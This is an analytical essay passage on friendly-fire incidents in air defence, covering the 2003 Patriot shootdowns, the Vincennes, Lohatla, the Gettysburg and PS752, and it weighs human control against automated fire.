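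Operators could have pressed a tab on the screen to see the target's speed, which should have distinguished a jet from a ballistic missile, but the interceptors launched before anyone did so. The screen then showed the target as destroyed, and the crew celebrated, not knowing that they had hit an American aircraft.

About 100 miles to the south, another battery's screens also changed White's flight leader, in a second F/A-18, from an unknown aircraft to a ballistic missile. That battery received orders to launch too, but its officers were further from the supposed threat and had more time, so they held fire while they examined the flight data. If Riggs's unnamed sources are right, a crew with enough time could have found the information on the display to prevent the first shot as well.

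Scharre uses the loss of the F/A-18 as an example of a "normal accident", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for a failure that arises when parts of a complex system interact in ways nobody expected. Ding agrees that this loss fits the description better than the Tornado's, since false tracks would have been hard to discover during development. But the problem was already known by April 2003. A Patriot unit in Jordan had seen false tracks before the invasion, according to an internal Army report that Riggs quotes, and the Army didn't tell units in Kuwait. At the battalion's headquarters in Kuwait, Riggs's team watched a contractor burst in shouting "Don't shoot!" when a Navy F/A-18 appeared as a missile. An officer was writing daily reports about the problem. The contractor's trainer could not reproduce the false tracks, so crews could not practise recognising them.

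The effect of the standby launchers was also predictable, because anyone who listed the four combinations of mode and launcher status could have seen that "ready" meant "fire" in one of them. Nobody could have foreseen exactly when the accident would happen, but both of its main causes were known.

### Seven minutes aboard the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on its way from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. The main source is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the investigation. General George Crist, the head of CENTCOM, and Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, added their own reviews.

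The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that combines a long-range radar with computers that track many targets at once. The ship first detected the airliner seven minutes and five seconds before the captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire. Rogers learned of a possible threat about four minutes before he made that decision. He spent most of those four minutes occupied with a gun battle that his ship and a frigate were fighting against Iranian boats. One of the Vincennes's two guns had jammed, and at one point the ship turned so sharply at 30 knots that it heeled over.

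The crew also had reasons to expect an attack from the air. An Iraqi jet had hit another American warship, the USS Stark, the year before. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civilian airport. Intelligence reports had warned of an operation around the 4 July holiday. An Iranian patrol plane was flying to the north-west, where it could have guided an attacker.

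Flight 655 took off 27 minutes late. It was inside its 20-mile-wide air corridor but three or four miles from the centre line that Rogers expected airliners to follow. It did not answer the ship's radio warnings.

The airliner's track carried the label "unidentified assumed hostile" from the start. A less redacted copy of the investigation, also from the U.S. Department of Defense, contains Crist's explanation that the regional command's own directives required ships to treat every track originating in Iran as an assumed enemy. Until Crist ordered a correction, an airliner leaving Iran started with a hostile label that was not based on evidence about the aircraft.

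### A stray reply from the airfield

The crew took the assumed enemy for an F-14 because of an IFF reply. Flight 655's transponder was sending a Mode III code, which civil aircraft use. But early in the flight, a sailor's console also showed a reply in Mode II, a military mode, with the code 1100. Intelligence had linked that code to Iranian F-14s, so the sailor announced an F-14.

The reply probably came from a different aircraft. The sailor had selected the airliner's track and set the IFF equipment to receive replies from the area around Bandar Abbas. That area, called a range gate, did not follow the selected aircraft, and the sailor had to move it by hand. As the airliner flew towards the ship, the equipment could have kept receiving replies from the airfield. Atmospheric conditions that day were carrying radio signals unusually far, so a military aircraft on the ground there may have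 sent the reply.

This closely resembles a mode error. An operator who selects a track would expect the next query to go to that aircraft, but the equipment kept its earlier setting. Investigators could not confirm where the signal came from. Crist noted that the ship received it only once and that the main radar system never registered it, while the civilian code remained. The air defence officers were still convinced they were facing an F-14.

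Crowe did not think the mistake was critical, because a military aircraft could send a civilian code or none at all, and Iranian fighters had shown no code during a clash that April. Without the F-14 label, the airliner would have remained an assumed enemy, and the crew would probably have treated it the same way. This is a fair point about the captain's options, but it also shows how much the initial "assumed enemy" label mattered.

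### Climbing on the tapes, descending in the reports

The ship's recordings show that Flight 655 climbed steadily. But when it was between 15 and 12 miles away, the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed track data to the rest of the team, began reporting that it was descending. The coordinator repeated this whenever the voice circuit was free, and was shouting by the end. About 20 to 30 seconds after the first report, Rogers gave the order to fire.

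According to Crist's review, the reported descent was about 1,000 feet for every mile. The coordinator believed the aircraft had reached 11,000 feet, so by nine miles it should have been between 5,000 and 8,000 feet, but it was above 13,000.

Investigators never fully explained the error. They brought in a psychiatrist and a physiologist, who suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which a person convinced that an attack is under way may reject or misperceive data that don't fit. The coordinator's own console would have shown the height increasing. Three other people on watch supported the report of a descent, but Crowe noted that they might not have reached that view independently.

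A second explanation involves track numbers. The Vincennes had first labelled the airliner track 4474, while a nearby American frigate, USS Sides, labelled it 4131. The ships shared data, and when Aegis matched both numbers to the same aircraft, it kept 4131. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* reports that the computer then assigned 4474 to a distant US Navy jet. When Rogers asked about 4474, someone answered that it was descending at 450 knots, which was correct for the Navy jet, but the airliner was flying at about 360 knots.

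The Navy's historians present this as fact, while Ding, citing a later reconstruction by a naval officer, Kristen Dotterway, presents it as possible. This explanation would account for how a competent person could read a screen correctly and report a descent. It fits less well with the coordinator's testimony about reporting a descent at 11 miles, possibly at 10, and at nine, because those distances match the airliner, not a jet over the Gulf of Oman. The coordinator could have taken the distance from one display and the height from another, but there is no proof of that.

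Ding also mentions a simpler possibility, that someone mistook the falling range for the altitude. This would fit the reported descent of 1,000 feet per mile, because a person who read 12 miles as 12,000 feet, then 11 miles as 11,000, would think the aircraft was descending at exactly that rate. The match is only weak evidence, since someone might also give 1,000 feet per mile as a round estimate.

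### What the screens left out

Rogers and the senior officers sat in front of four screens, each 42 inches square. The screens showed every track's position, course, speed and identity, but could not show its altitude in real time. To find the altitude, someone had to look at a smaller display of text and numbers at an individual console.

The small display showed the current altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so an operator had to remember an earlier reading and compare the two. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, had argued for a rate-of-change indicator in the 1970s. He had served in the Vietnam War on ships with forerunners of the system, and told Ding of "literally screaming at my boss" over the issue.

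Even so, one look at the small display would probably have raised doubts. The officer advising Rogers on air defence sat directly in front of it but did not check it, and later explained that there was "no reason to doubt" people who had been reliable before. Rogers did not normally use such a display either, because the operators were better trained to read it, and his large screen was set to follow the boats. A less experienced officer had taken over the adviser's usual job, and Crist thought this had removed a double check.

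A trend arrow on the small display might therefore have gone unseen too, but on the large screens it would have been in front of everyone who needed it. Crowe recommended examining whether to put one there, and wanted the most important data together on the large screens so that officers would not have to look back and forth.

Crowe and Crist disagreed about how much the wrong altitude influenced the decision. Crist thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it unlikely to have settled the matter, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles could still have attacked, and this one was closing on the ship without answering. Rogers testified that the altitude was one piece of information among many. However, he had already held fire at 20 miles, when the adviser wanted to shoot, because the ship had detected none of the radar signals a fighter would send.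 He might also have waited if he had heard that the aircraft was climbing.

The captain of the Sides, which had less advanced equipment, saw a gradual climb and no fighter radar signals, and correctly judged the aircraft to be an airliner. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, he didn't tell the Vincennes because he assumed that a ship with Aegis had a better picture than his own.

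### Disbelieving the machine, or misreading it

Kahn and colleagues contrast the Vincennes crew, who in their view trusted the machine too little, with Patriot crews, who trusted it too much. The Navy, unlike the Army, had several sailors help identify each track and warned them that equipment such as IFF could fail.

The contrast is useful, but Aegis had not identified the aircraft as civilian. Crowe's review states that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft and that nobody had ever advertised that it could. It provided a correct altitude and a civilian transponder code, which people had to interpret. The crew drew the wrong conclusion from mixed IFF replies and misread the altitude or never looked at it, but they did not overrule a label reading "airliner". Telling them to trust the computer more would have helped only if they had also read the right number for the right track.

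The official verdict was human error under stress. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* quotes Fogarty's finding that Aegis was "working exceptionally well" that day, though its displays could have been clearer. Crowe put the main responsibility on Iran, for starting the fight with the boats and letting an airliner fly into it. Crist issued a letter of censure to the air-defence adviser, but Defence Secretary Frank Carlucci had it withdrawn on Crowe's advice. Carlucci also announced psychological testing for Aegis operators and changes to the displays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

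Ding objects that this leaves out the people who designed the system. The 153-page investigation refers to Rogers more than 70 times and never mentions RCA. Jaffe recalled that the company would write a specification, send it to the Navy and then get one meeting of a few hours to discuss it, which was too little for designing a display. By the time crews could try the system, its basic design was hard to change.

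Jaffe lost the argument at the time, which may have coloured his recollections. Better evidence comes from a General Accounting Office review of Aegis testing. It was published three weeks after the shootdown but was based on interviews completed that March, so hindsight could hardly have shaped them. The auditors found that test crews could often work out the direction, timing and type of the next threat. Such tests would give them little practice at deciding whether there was a threat at all, which Rogers had to do first.

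Fogarty and Ding mostly answer different questions, since Aegis could have worked exactly as its designers intended and still have been hard to use in combat. Its design explains well why a false altitude report went uncorrected for 20 or 30 seconds when the correct data was available in the room, but less well why the coordinator made the report, unless the reused track number was to blame. The "assumed enemy" label came from a command directive, so a better screen would have shown it just as clearly.

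### The gun at Lohatla

On 12 October 2007, an anti-aircraft gun fired on its own side during a live-fire exercise at Lohatla, a South African army training area, killing nine soldiers. Most reports give the number of injured as 14, although some early ones gave fewer. The gun, an Oerlikon GDF-005, has two 35-millimetre barrels and an automatic loader, and either a fire-control computer or the crew can aim it.

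The cause is disputed. An army spokesman first said that the gun had jammed and then begun firing uncontrollably, and that the problem was assumed to be mechanical. Within days, the South African press raised the possibility of a software fault. The government later reportedly blamed a mechanical fault as well. Press accounts are a weak basis for choosing between the two explanations, and a fault in the controls could involve both mechanical and software problems.

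The popular account of the Lohatla accident, in which a robot gun turned on its crew, goes beyond the evidence. A broken part could swing a loaded gun towards people even if no program had chosen them as a target. The accident is therefore poor evidence about errors in automated target selection, but it does show how little a person nearby can do about a fast weapon that is already firing. This type of gun has two barrels, each firing about 550 rounds a minute, which together makes roughly 18 rounds a second. If a soldier needed two seconds to understand what was happening and one more to reach a switch, the gun could fire about 55 rounds in that time.

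### Where a person could have stepped in

According to Hawley, the tactical director in the F/A-18 case approved a shot without knowing it. A message such as "batteries in automatic: this order will fire" would have addressed that misunderstanding, but it would have delayed the shot by a few seconds if the missile had been real.

The same message would have been useless on the Vincennes, because Rogers knew that he was ordering missiles to be fired and meant to do it. If asked to confirm, he would have relied on the same false information. He needed someone to read out the altitude of track 4131 from a screen, which would have taken a few of the 20 or 30 seconds available.

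Once the gun at Lohatla was firing, the crew had no decision to confirm and no misread number to correct. Whether the fault was in a part or in the software, people had to be protected before the first round, either by barriers that stopped the barrels from turning towards them or by being kept out of the gun's reach.

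## Faulty friend-or-foe data and units out of contact

A crew that reads its screen correctly can still fire at a friend if the data is wrong or incomplete. In December 2024, after weeks of trouble with its IFF and data link, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy fighter. In January 2020, an Iranian missile unit shot down an airliner that Iran's air-defence coordinators had cleared to depart.

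### How several sensors make one picture

A warship or missile battery can see only part of the sky with its own radar, so its computers add tracks from other units, identification friend or foe (IFF) replies and position reports from friendly aircraft. This shared air picture is a map on which every unit should see the same objects with the same identities.

Each radar measures the distance and direction to an object. To place the object on the common map, the computer also needs the radar's position and the direction the radar faces. If that direction is wrong by one degree, an object 60 kilometres away appears about a kilometre from its true position. The unit then sends the track to the other units over a data link, and their computers check whether it matches a track they already have.

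American ships and fighters use a data link called Link 16. Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* explains that a fighter on this link automatically transmits its location, its identity and some details of its status. This gives a ship's crew a second electronic way to recognise a friend, one that doesn't require a query as IFF does.

Position reports also have to be recent. A jet flying at 250 metres a second covers 2.5 kilometres in ten seconds. If its last report is ten seconds old and the computer doesn't allow for that movement, it may fail to match the report to the radar track. The crew could then see a friendly symbol where the jet used to be and an unknown track where it is now.

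### Why a fault looks like an unknown aircraft

A track can lack a friendly mark for at least five reasons.

| Why the mark is missing | Where the fault is |
|---|---|
| The object is an enemy missile or aircraft | There is no fault |
| A friendly aircraft's transponder has failed | On the aircraft |
| The ship receives the IFF reply but doesn't display it | On the ship |
| The ship's computer doesn't match the reply to the right track | On the ship |
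| The aircraft's Link 16 position report doesn't arrive | On the aircraft, on the ship or in the link |

Unless the equipment also warns of its own faults, the operator sees the same unmarked track in all five cases.

Mode 5, the successor to the Mode 4 IFF that performed poorly in 2003, guards against one of these faults. *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*, by the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), describes a "lethal interrogation", a final query that a ship or aircraft sends before it releases a weapon. A friendly transponder should answer even in standby, but the answer is useful only if the shooter's equipment can display it.

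A hidden equipment fault can greatly reduce the chance that an unidentified track is hostile. Suppose that, in the earlier invented example of 1,000 friendly aircraft and 10 hostile ones, 2 per cent of friendly aircraft fail to answer IFF and 2 per cent fail to appear on the data link. If the two failures are independent, only 0.04 per cent of friendly aircraft, or 0.4 aircraft on average, will lack both an IFF reply and a data-link entry. A track that lacks both is then about 96 per cent likely to be hostile. But if the ship's own equipment has stopped showing IFF replies and data-link entries, all 1,000 friendly aircraft will lack both, and the same track is only about 1 per cent likely to be hostile.

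Under the earlier rule for weighing the two kinds of loss, the first figure would usually justify firing and the second rarely would. The track is the same in both cases, so the crew can choose correctly only if they know whether their own equipment works.

If several aircraft give no IFF reply at once, the fault may be at the receiving end, whereas a single silent aircraft suggests a fault on that aircraft. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* raises this question about the three American F-15Es lost over Kuwait in March 2026. If each had an independent 2 per cent chance of a failed transponder, all three would fail together about eight times in a million. However, nobody has published evidence that IFF played any part in those losses. Several silent tracks are also weak evidence of a receiving fault during a missile attack, because enemy missiles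 would produce them too.

### The Gettysburg and its strike group

The Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the strike group of warships that accompanies the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman. TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* describes the ship as the most advanced cruiser of its class in service, after a long modernisation that included its air defences.

The ship had operated with the rest of the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. Before the deployment, the Navy had cut a ten-day training voyage for the whole group to two days because it was short of refuelling ships, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). A strike group official told investigators that two days left no time to try another approach if the first didn't work.

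The Navy released its 152-page investigation, with many passages blacked out, in December 2025. Most of the times below come from the investigation, as reported by Air Force Times. They are in UTC, which puts the shots late on 21 December, when it was already 22 December in the Red Sea.

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Preceding weeks | The ship's IFF and Link 16 fail repeatedly |
| 18 December | The Gettysburg joins the Truman in the Red Sea |
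| 21 December, about 5 p.m. | The strike group launches air strikes on the Houthis in Yemen |
| About 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. | Link 16 is down |
| Later that night | The jets return while a helicopter landing reduces the ship's radar coverage |
| 11.25 p.m. | The Gettysburg fires at a friendly jet, whose crew eject |
| 92 seconds later | It fires at a second jet and narrowly misses |
| Soon afterwards | It prepares to fire at a third jet, but someone shouts "abort" |

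### How friendly jets became unknown tracks

The Gettysburg's crew had good reason to expect missiles. The Houthis responded to the air strikes sooner than the crew expected. According to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*, the strike group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, and there were reports of more drones in the air.

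The crew knew much less about their own aircraft. The ship had taken no part in planning the strikes, and people on watch did not understand when the jets would leave or how they would return. Commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships because of the early Houthi response. This surprised the Gettysburg's captain, who called superiors to voice concern. As the jets returned, some messages went unacknowledged, and observers aboard the cruiser came to believe that every friendly aircraft had landed, which would have made it very unlikely that an unknown track was friendly.

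The crew had reduced the main radar's coverage so that the ship's helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the shots. At about the same time, the ship's IFF was malfunctioning, and an E-2D Hawkeye, an aircraft that provides radar surveillance for the whole group, had a radar fault. Two of the returning jets appeared as unknown tracks, and the crew took them for anti-ship cruise missiles. As with the Tornado in 2003, the jets' heading did little to distinguish them from missiles.

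The first jet was a tanker that had just refuelled the second. The tanker's crew watched the missile rise from the cruiser and at first assumed it was meant for a drone. They ejected after it turned towards them. The crew of the second jet saw the explosion and accelerated away from the next missile, which passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them.

### Why the crew trusted the picture

TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigators' list of intermittent faults in identification friend or foe (IFF). Old replies stayed on the screen, Mode 5 replies did not appear, and the computer failed to match replies with tracks from the network that ships use to share radar data.

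An intermittent fault is in some ways worse than a complete breakdown. If IFF marked no aircraft as friendly for a whole day, the crew would notice and stop relying on it. But if it marks friendly jets correctly for most of the day, they have little reason to doubt it when a mark is missing.

The watch also changed while the jets were returning. The new operators did not know that IFF was malfunctioning, according to The Washington Times (2025). The crew had not properly reported the failures up the chain of command. Investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that both IFF and Link 16 were working. In the invented example, this belief raises a 1 per cent chance to 96 per cent.

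The role of the evening's data-link outage is less clear. Link 16 had been back for more than two hours when the Gettysburg fired. But the investigation also listed a problem with Link 16 position reports among the ship's deficiencies, so the link could have been working without showing where the jets were. Station HYPO, writing before the Navy published its findings, relayed a report that the jet was not transmitting on Link 16 at the time. If so, part of the fault may have been on the aircraft.

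Fatigue may have made this worse. Some sailors had been on watch for more than nine hours, according to WHRO's *Navy finds USS Truman’s stint in Red Sea was marred* (2025).

### Nearly five minutes without an order

At 11.25 p.m. a lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed blue tracks, which mark friendly forces, where a supposed enemy missile had been. Someone then called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us."

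For almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire, hold fire or break off. The Gettysburg fired its second missile during that time. TWZ reports that people called for a ceasefire but that others ignored or did not hear the calls. Both accounts can be true if people other than the battle watch captain made the calls.

The correct identity of at least one jet had therefore reached a screen in the strike group by about the time of the first shot. The shared picture differed within the group, and the cruiser that fired had the worse version. It isn't clear whether the blue tracks appeared before or after the cruiser fired its first missile.

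Investigators concluded that the admiral commanding the strike group should have stopped the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. The admiral would have had to recognise the mistake and get an order to the cruiser within 92 seconds. A standing rule that anyone who suspects friendly fire must call a halt at once would have made this easier, but halting fire during a real missile attack is also dangerous.

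The shout of "abort" that saved the third jet came only after the ship had fired two missiles. It is an example of what the Navy calls forceful backup, in which people speak up when they think a superior is about to make a mistake.

### A wrong decision and a fault across the fleet

The investigation judged the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and wrong given all the information available to the captain. The Navy replaced the captain the following month. The investigation also found that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. The Washington Times mentions "multiple data points" that should have shown that the jets were friendly.

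The same investigation found that the ship had faulty IFF, an unreliable data link and a crew who were not proficient enough. It concluded that the captain could have understood and compensated for these weaknesses. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reports that investigators also criticised the crew for relying too heavily on the ship's technology.

The captain could not have repaired the software at sea. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem "was not just a cruiser issue" and affected ships "across the board". More than 30 American warships had taken part in the fighting in the region, and the Navy had found several faults in their Aegis software. By December 2025 it had spent more than $55 million on correcting Aegis deficiencies since the shootdown. This included the IFF repair, for which the Navy has not given a separate cost.

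Short official summaries make the shootdown look like an entirely human failure. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes it to poor joint training, a lack of forceful backup and a lack of cohesion, and does not mention IFF or Link 16. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed, although it describes the IFF malfunction a few paragraphs later.

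The two findings are compatible because they concern different steps. Faulty equipment is a good explanation for why the jets appeared as unknown tracks, but it doesn't fully explain why people took an unknown track for a missile or fired without settling the doubt. The captain's surprise at the reassigned jets suggests the captain knew that more friendly aircraft than planned were in the air that night, which was a reason to check whether all of them had landed.

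The published version leaves open whether Aegis or a person first labelled the tracks as missiles. The case is therefore strong evidence about what people do with bad data, but weaker evidence about automatic classification.

Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, accepted some responsibility. He wrote that a proper assessment of the strike group's equipment and skills would have encouraged "a questioning attitude". The Gettysburg's crew needed to know which equipment was failing before they could question it.

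### An airliner in the wrong place on the map

On 8 January 2020, an air-defence unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, a Boeing 737 that had taken off from Tehran for Kyiv about five minutes earlier. All 176 people on board died. The unit used a Tor-M1, a tracked vehicle that carries its own radar and eight missiles.

Iran was on high alert after the United States killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. According to World of Aviation, the military raised the air-defence alert level at about 4 a.m. and took over responsibility for authorising flights. It approved flight 752 at 6.10 a.m. AINonline's *Iran Says Air Defense System Failings Caused PS752 Shootdown* (2020) reports that the approval came from the Air Defence Coordination Centre. Part of the air-defence organisation therefore knew about the airliner.

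In a factual report of July 2020, Iran's Civil Aviation Organisation wrote that the Revolutionary Guard had moved the missile unit and that its crew had then failed to realign the radar. DW reports the resulting error as 107 degrees, although later accounts give 105.

An error of that kind rotates the whole picture around the missile unit. An aircraft due north would appear a little south of east or a little south of west, depending on the direction of the error. If the aircraft were 10 kilometres away, its symbol would be about 16 kilometres from its true position. Its distance from the unit, height and speed would still be right. An airliner on its normal route would look to the operator like an aircraft on a route where no flight was due.

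The crew of the cruiser Gettysburg lacked data that would have identified the jets as friendly, whereas the Iranian operator had a complete track that showed the aircraft in the wrong place. Even a correct list of departures might have misled the operator, because no flight on it would have matched the symbol on the screen.

### No answer from command

The operator reported the object to command as a threat. WGBH's *Iranian Report Details Chain Of Mistakes In Shooting Down Ukrainian Passenger Plane* (2020) states that command then failed to respond, whereas Jersey Evening Post reports that the crew could not communicate with their command centre. The difference affects who was at fault, but the operator would have heard nothing in either case. Silence on the radio can mean that command has no objection, is busy or never received the message.

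Canada's forensic team notes in *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752* that, by Iran's own account, the operator had to contact a coordination centre to verify a target and get approval to fire. The operator fired twice without approval. The rule failed because the weapon could still fire without a second person's consent.

According to the Iranian report, the unit would not have targeted the aircraft if any one of the mistakes had not happened. This is plausible, since a correctly aligned radar would have shown the airliner on its expected route and a single reply from command could have identified it. But this account also makes the misalignment look like one person's slip followed by bad luck, and the Canadian team disputed that.

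### What Iran's account leaves out

The Canadian team argued in *Command and Control Failures* that the misalignment would probably have skewed the direction of every target equally. Other airliners had left Tehran before flight 752, and the team thought that, under Iran's stated procedures, the operator had very likely been in contact with command several times to identify them. The team concluded that the 105-degree error "should have been obvious" to the unit's immediate command, because comparing any of those reports with the real departures should have revealed it.

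This argument is convincing about the effect of a rotated picture, which follows from geometry. But its claim about earlier conversations is inferred from procedures that the unit may not have followed. If the operator hadn't reported the earlier flights, command would have had nothing to compare.

Iran's final report, published in March 2021, does little to settle the matter. It has 285 pages in Persian and English, but AFP counted only two paragraphs on the causes (*Iran report on downed Ukrainian jet absolves armed forces*, 2021). Ukraine called it a cynical attempt to hide the truth, and Canada said it contained no hard facts or evidence. According to the Canadian team, the report indicates that a coordination centre had civilian radar data and flight information for flight 752, but doesn't show whether anyone passed this to the missile unit.

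Neither side's account is ideal evidence, because Iran's investigators were examining their own country's armed forces, and Canada had lost 55 citizens and worked from outside Iran. Canada's official role in the Iranian inquiry was small. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Air transportation safety investigation A20F0002* describes an expert who could review the facts Iran released and monitor progress. The claim of a misalignment depends on Iran's account. The two sides agree about the missiles and that, if Iran's description of the procedures is accurate, the operator fired without the required approval.

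### Deciding without knowing what has failed

In both cases a person decided to fire while somebody else had better information. The Truman's strike group had a screen showing friendly tracks, and Iran's coordination centre had approved the airliner's departure. That information did not reach the decision-maker in time, and the decision-maker's screen gave no clear sign that anything was missing or wrong.

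The Tornado's loss followed a similar pattern, since the gaps in the Patriot crew's information did not alter the missile symbol on their screen.

However, the Gettysburg's captain had the authority to fire and used it badly, while the Iranian operator apparently fired without authority. The radar fault was also easier to find than the IFF fault. An operator could detect a badly misaligned radar by checking it against one aircraft whose position was already known, but an IFF system with an intermittent fault might pass a test and still fail later.

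In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) studied air-defence failures, including the shooting down of flight 752, and proposed three conditions for a person to have real control over an attack. The person must understand how the system works and where it is weak, understand the situation, and be able to examine the machine's choices rather than just trust them. Bode and Watts support a treaty limiting autonomous weapons, but their conditions are useful even for weapons that people fire themselves.

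The first condition should also cover the current state of the equipment. A crew can learn in training that IFF sometimes fails and that a radar needs realigning after a move, but at the console they also need to know whether IFF has failed since the last watch and whether anyone has checked the radar's alignment since the unit arrived.

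## Which safeguards work and what they cost

Experts drew different conclusions about human control from the 2003 Patriot shootdowns. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control. Hawley, who had studied the crews for the Army, came to doubt that people could reliably supervise such a fast system. Other writers argue that waiting for a person's approval can make a fast defence worse, because attackers get through while the crew is checking.

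### The dangerous middle ground

The argument for more human control is that a crew can have information that the software lacks. In 2003 a well-informed officer would have known that Iraq was firing few missiles and that friendly jets were constantly passing overhead. The Board wanted operators to have more than an approval button, and expected operator control to require new software, displays and training. ARI wants Congress to guarantee time for a human decision. It adds that people can recognise some tricks that cause a trained program to make mistakes, such as tape on a road sign that makes the program misread it.

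Hawley objects that people are bad at watching a quiet screen and then taking over within seconds. He calls reliable supervision of a complex automated system "an unreasonable performance expectation". He places today's systems in what the design writer Donald Norman called the "dangerous middle ground" between manual control and reliable automation. The computer does so much that operators get less practice and pay less attention, but it still makes mistakes that only they can catch. An army that automates a manual system may therefore lose its crews' skill before the computer is reliable.

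Hawley has become more pessimistic. In 2004 his team recommended redesigning Patriot's command arrangements around effective supervision and developing more expert crews. By 2017 he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for people supervising a nearly autonomous weapon. He doesn't conclude that armies should remove the operators, because he expects the software to depend on them for the foreseeable future.

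In *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, the philosopher Davidovic (2022) argues against relying on human approval. If a ship's self-defence system works better without a person approving each shot, the navy can't justify keeping that person there on safety grounds. Davidovic also suspects that human control is often an illusion. Developers test a weapon together with its operators, and if the operators keep rejecting correct recommendations, the developers change the display or the training until the operators accept them.

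In Davidovic's invented example, testers distrust a good algorithm whenever the target is next to something that looks like a school bus but isn't. Once the developers remove the misleading detail from the display, the testers agree with the algorithm and are right more often. But an operator with that display might also approve a shot beside a real school bus.

The argument about speed depends on whether the system works better without human approval. To test this, a military would have to run the same tracks through the system with and without that approval, and count the friendly aircraft shot at and the attackers missed. No such comparison is public for Patriot or Aegis. The result would probably differ between a raid by dozens of missiles and a quiet day with thousands of friendly flights.

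The three positions are closer than they look. The Board accepted, and Hawley agrees, that heavy missile attacks need largely automatic operation, while Davidovic supports human approval wherever it makes a system safer. The choice between automatic operation and human approval therefore depends largely on how often a crew will face more tracks than it can check.

### Twelve tracks in a minute

Suppose that checking one track takes 20 seconds and a crew must decide on 12 tracks within a minute. One operator can check three. The battery fires at all of the other nine in automatic mode and at none of them in semi-automatic mode, so whoever chose the mode has in effect already decided what happens to them.

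The table shows the average result if the computer has labelled all 12 tracks as missiles and the operator picks three at random and judges them correctly.

| What the 12 tracks really are | Automatic mode | Semi-automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| 11 missiles and 1 friendly jet | Fires at 0.75 friendly jets and misses no missiles | Fires at no friendly jets but leaves 8.25 missiles unengaged |
| 1 missile and 11 friendly jets | Fires at 8.25 friendly jets and misses no missiles | Fires at no friendly jets but leaves 0.75 missiles unengaged |

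Which mode is safer depends on the situation. A commander has good reason to choose automatic mode when expecting a mass raid, and to avoid it when many friendly aircraft are in the air.

Four operators could check all 12 tracks if each could work alone. But if every check requires a 20-second call to a headquarters that can take only one call at a time, they will still complete only three checks.

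Crews could also check faster. ARI proposes a legal minimum of five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon fires. At that pace one operator could just get through 12 tracks in a minute, with no time to call anyone or look anything up. ARI bases the figure partly on a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars, which is a weak guide to air defence. ARI calls five seconds the bare minimum for judgement and would exempt defensive systems that can't tolerate any delay. Those exemptions could cover many of the cases when crews are most rushed.

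Software could make better use of the minute by picking out the three most doubtful tracks for the operator. This works only if the software can tell which tracks are doubtful, and the British Tornado appeared to the Patriot crew simply as a missile. Jones and colleagues simulated a related approach, in which people decide under low pressure, software assists them under moderate pressure, and software decides alone under high pressure. They left the timing of human decisions for future work, so their simulations are weak evidence of when a crew should hand over to software.

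### What each safeguard is for

Several safeguards try to reduce the number of tracks a person has to check, or to make each check more useful.

| Safeguard | Error it mainly addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic fire for some target classes only | Missing fast missiles while waiting for approval | More settings to choose and remember |
| Safe return corridors | Firing at friendly aircraft whose IFF has failed | Less freedom for pilots and more coordination |
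| Authority held at a higher level | Hasty shots by a poorly informed crew | Time, and dependence on a radio link |
| Confirmation by an independent sensor | False tracks and wrong labels from one radar | More equipment, and missed threats that only one sensor can see |
| Displays that show failed inputs | Treating missing data as evidence of a threat | False warnings and clutter |
| Longer training with surprises | Trusting the computer in unusual cases | Soldiers' time, instructors and longer postings |
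| Testing after each software change | New faults introduced by an upgrade | Delay in delivering corrections |

### Automatic fire for some targets only

Aegis can operate at four levels of automation. According to Davidovic, a commander assigns a level to each kind of threat, depending partly on where the ship is. For example, a captain could let the system fire by itself at fast missiles but require approval for anything that looks like an aircraft. In a raid, the operator could then concentrate on checking the aircraft.

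A rule that limits automatic fire to certain types of target relies on the computer's label, which can be wrong. Patriot labelled both of the aircraft it shot down in 2003 as missiles, so allowing automatic fire only at missiles would have saved neither. Limiting automatic fire to ballistic missiles could have protected the Tornado, which Patriot had labelled as an anti-radiation missile, but not the F/A-18.

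Each extra choice also gives crews more to remember. If each of five kinds of threat can be set to one of four levels of automation, there are 4⁵, or 1,024, possible combinations. Patriot had only four combinations of mode and launcher status in April 2003, and an officer apparently still confused them.

### Corridors and higher authority

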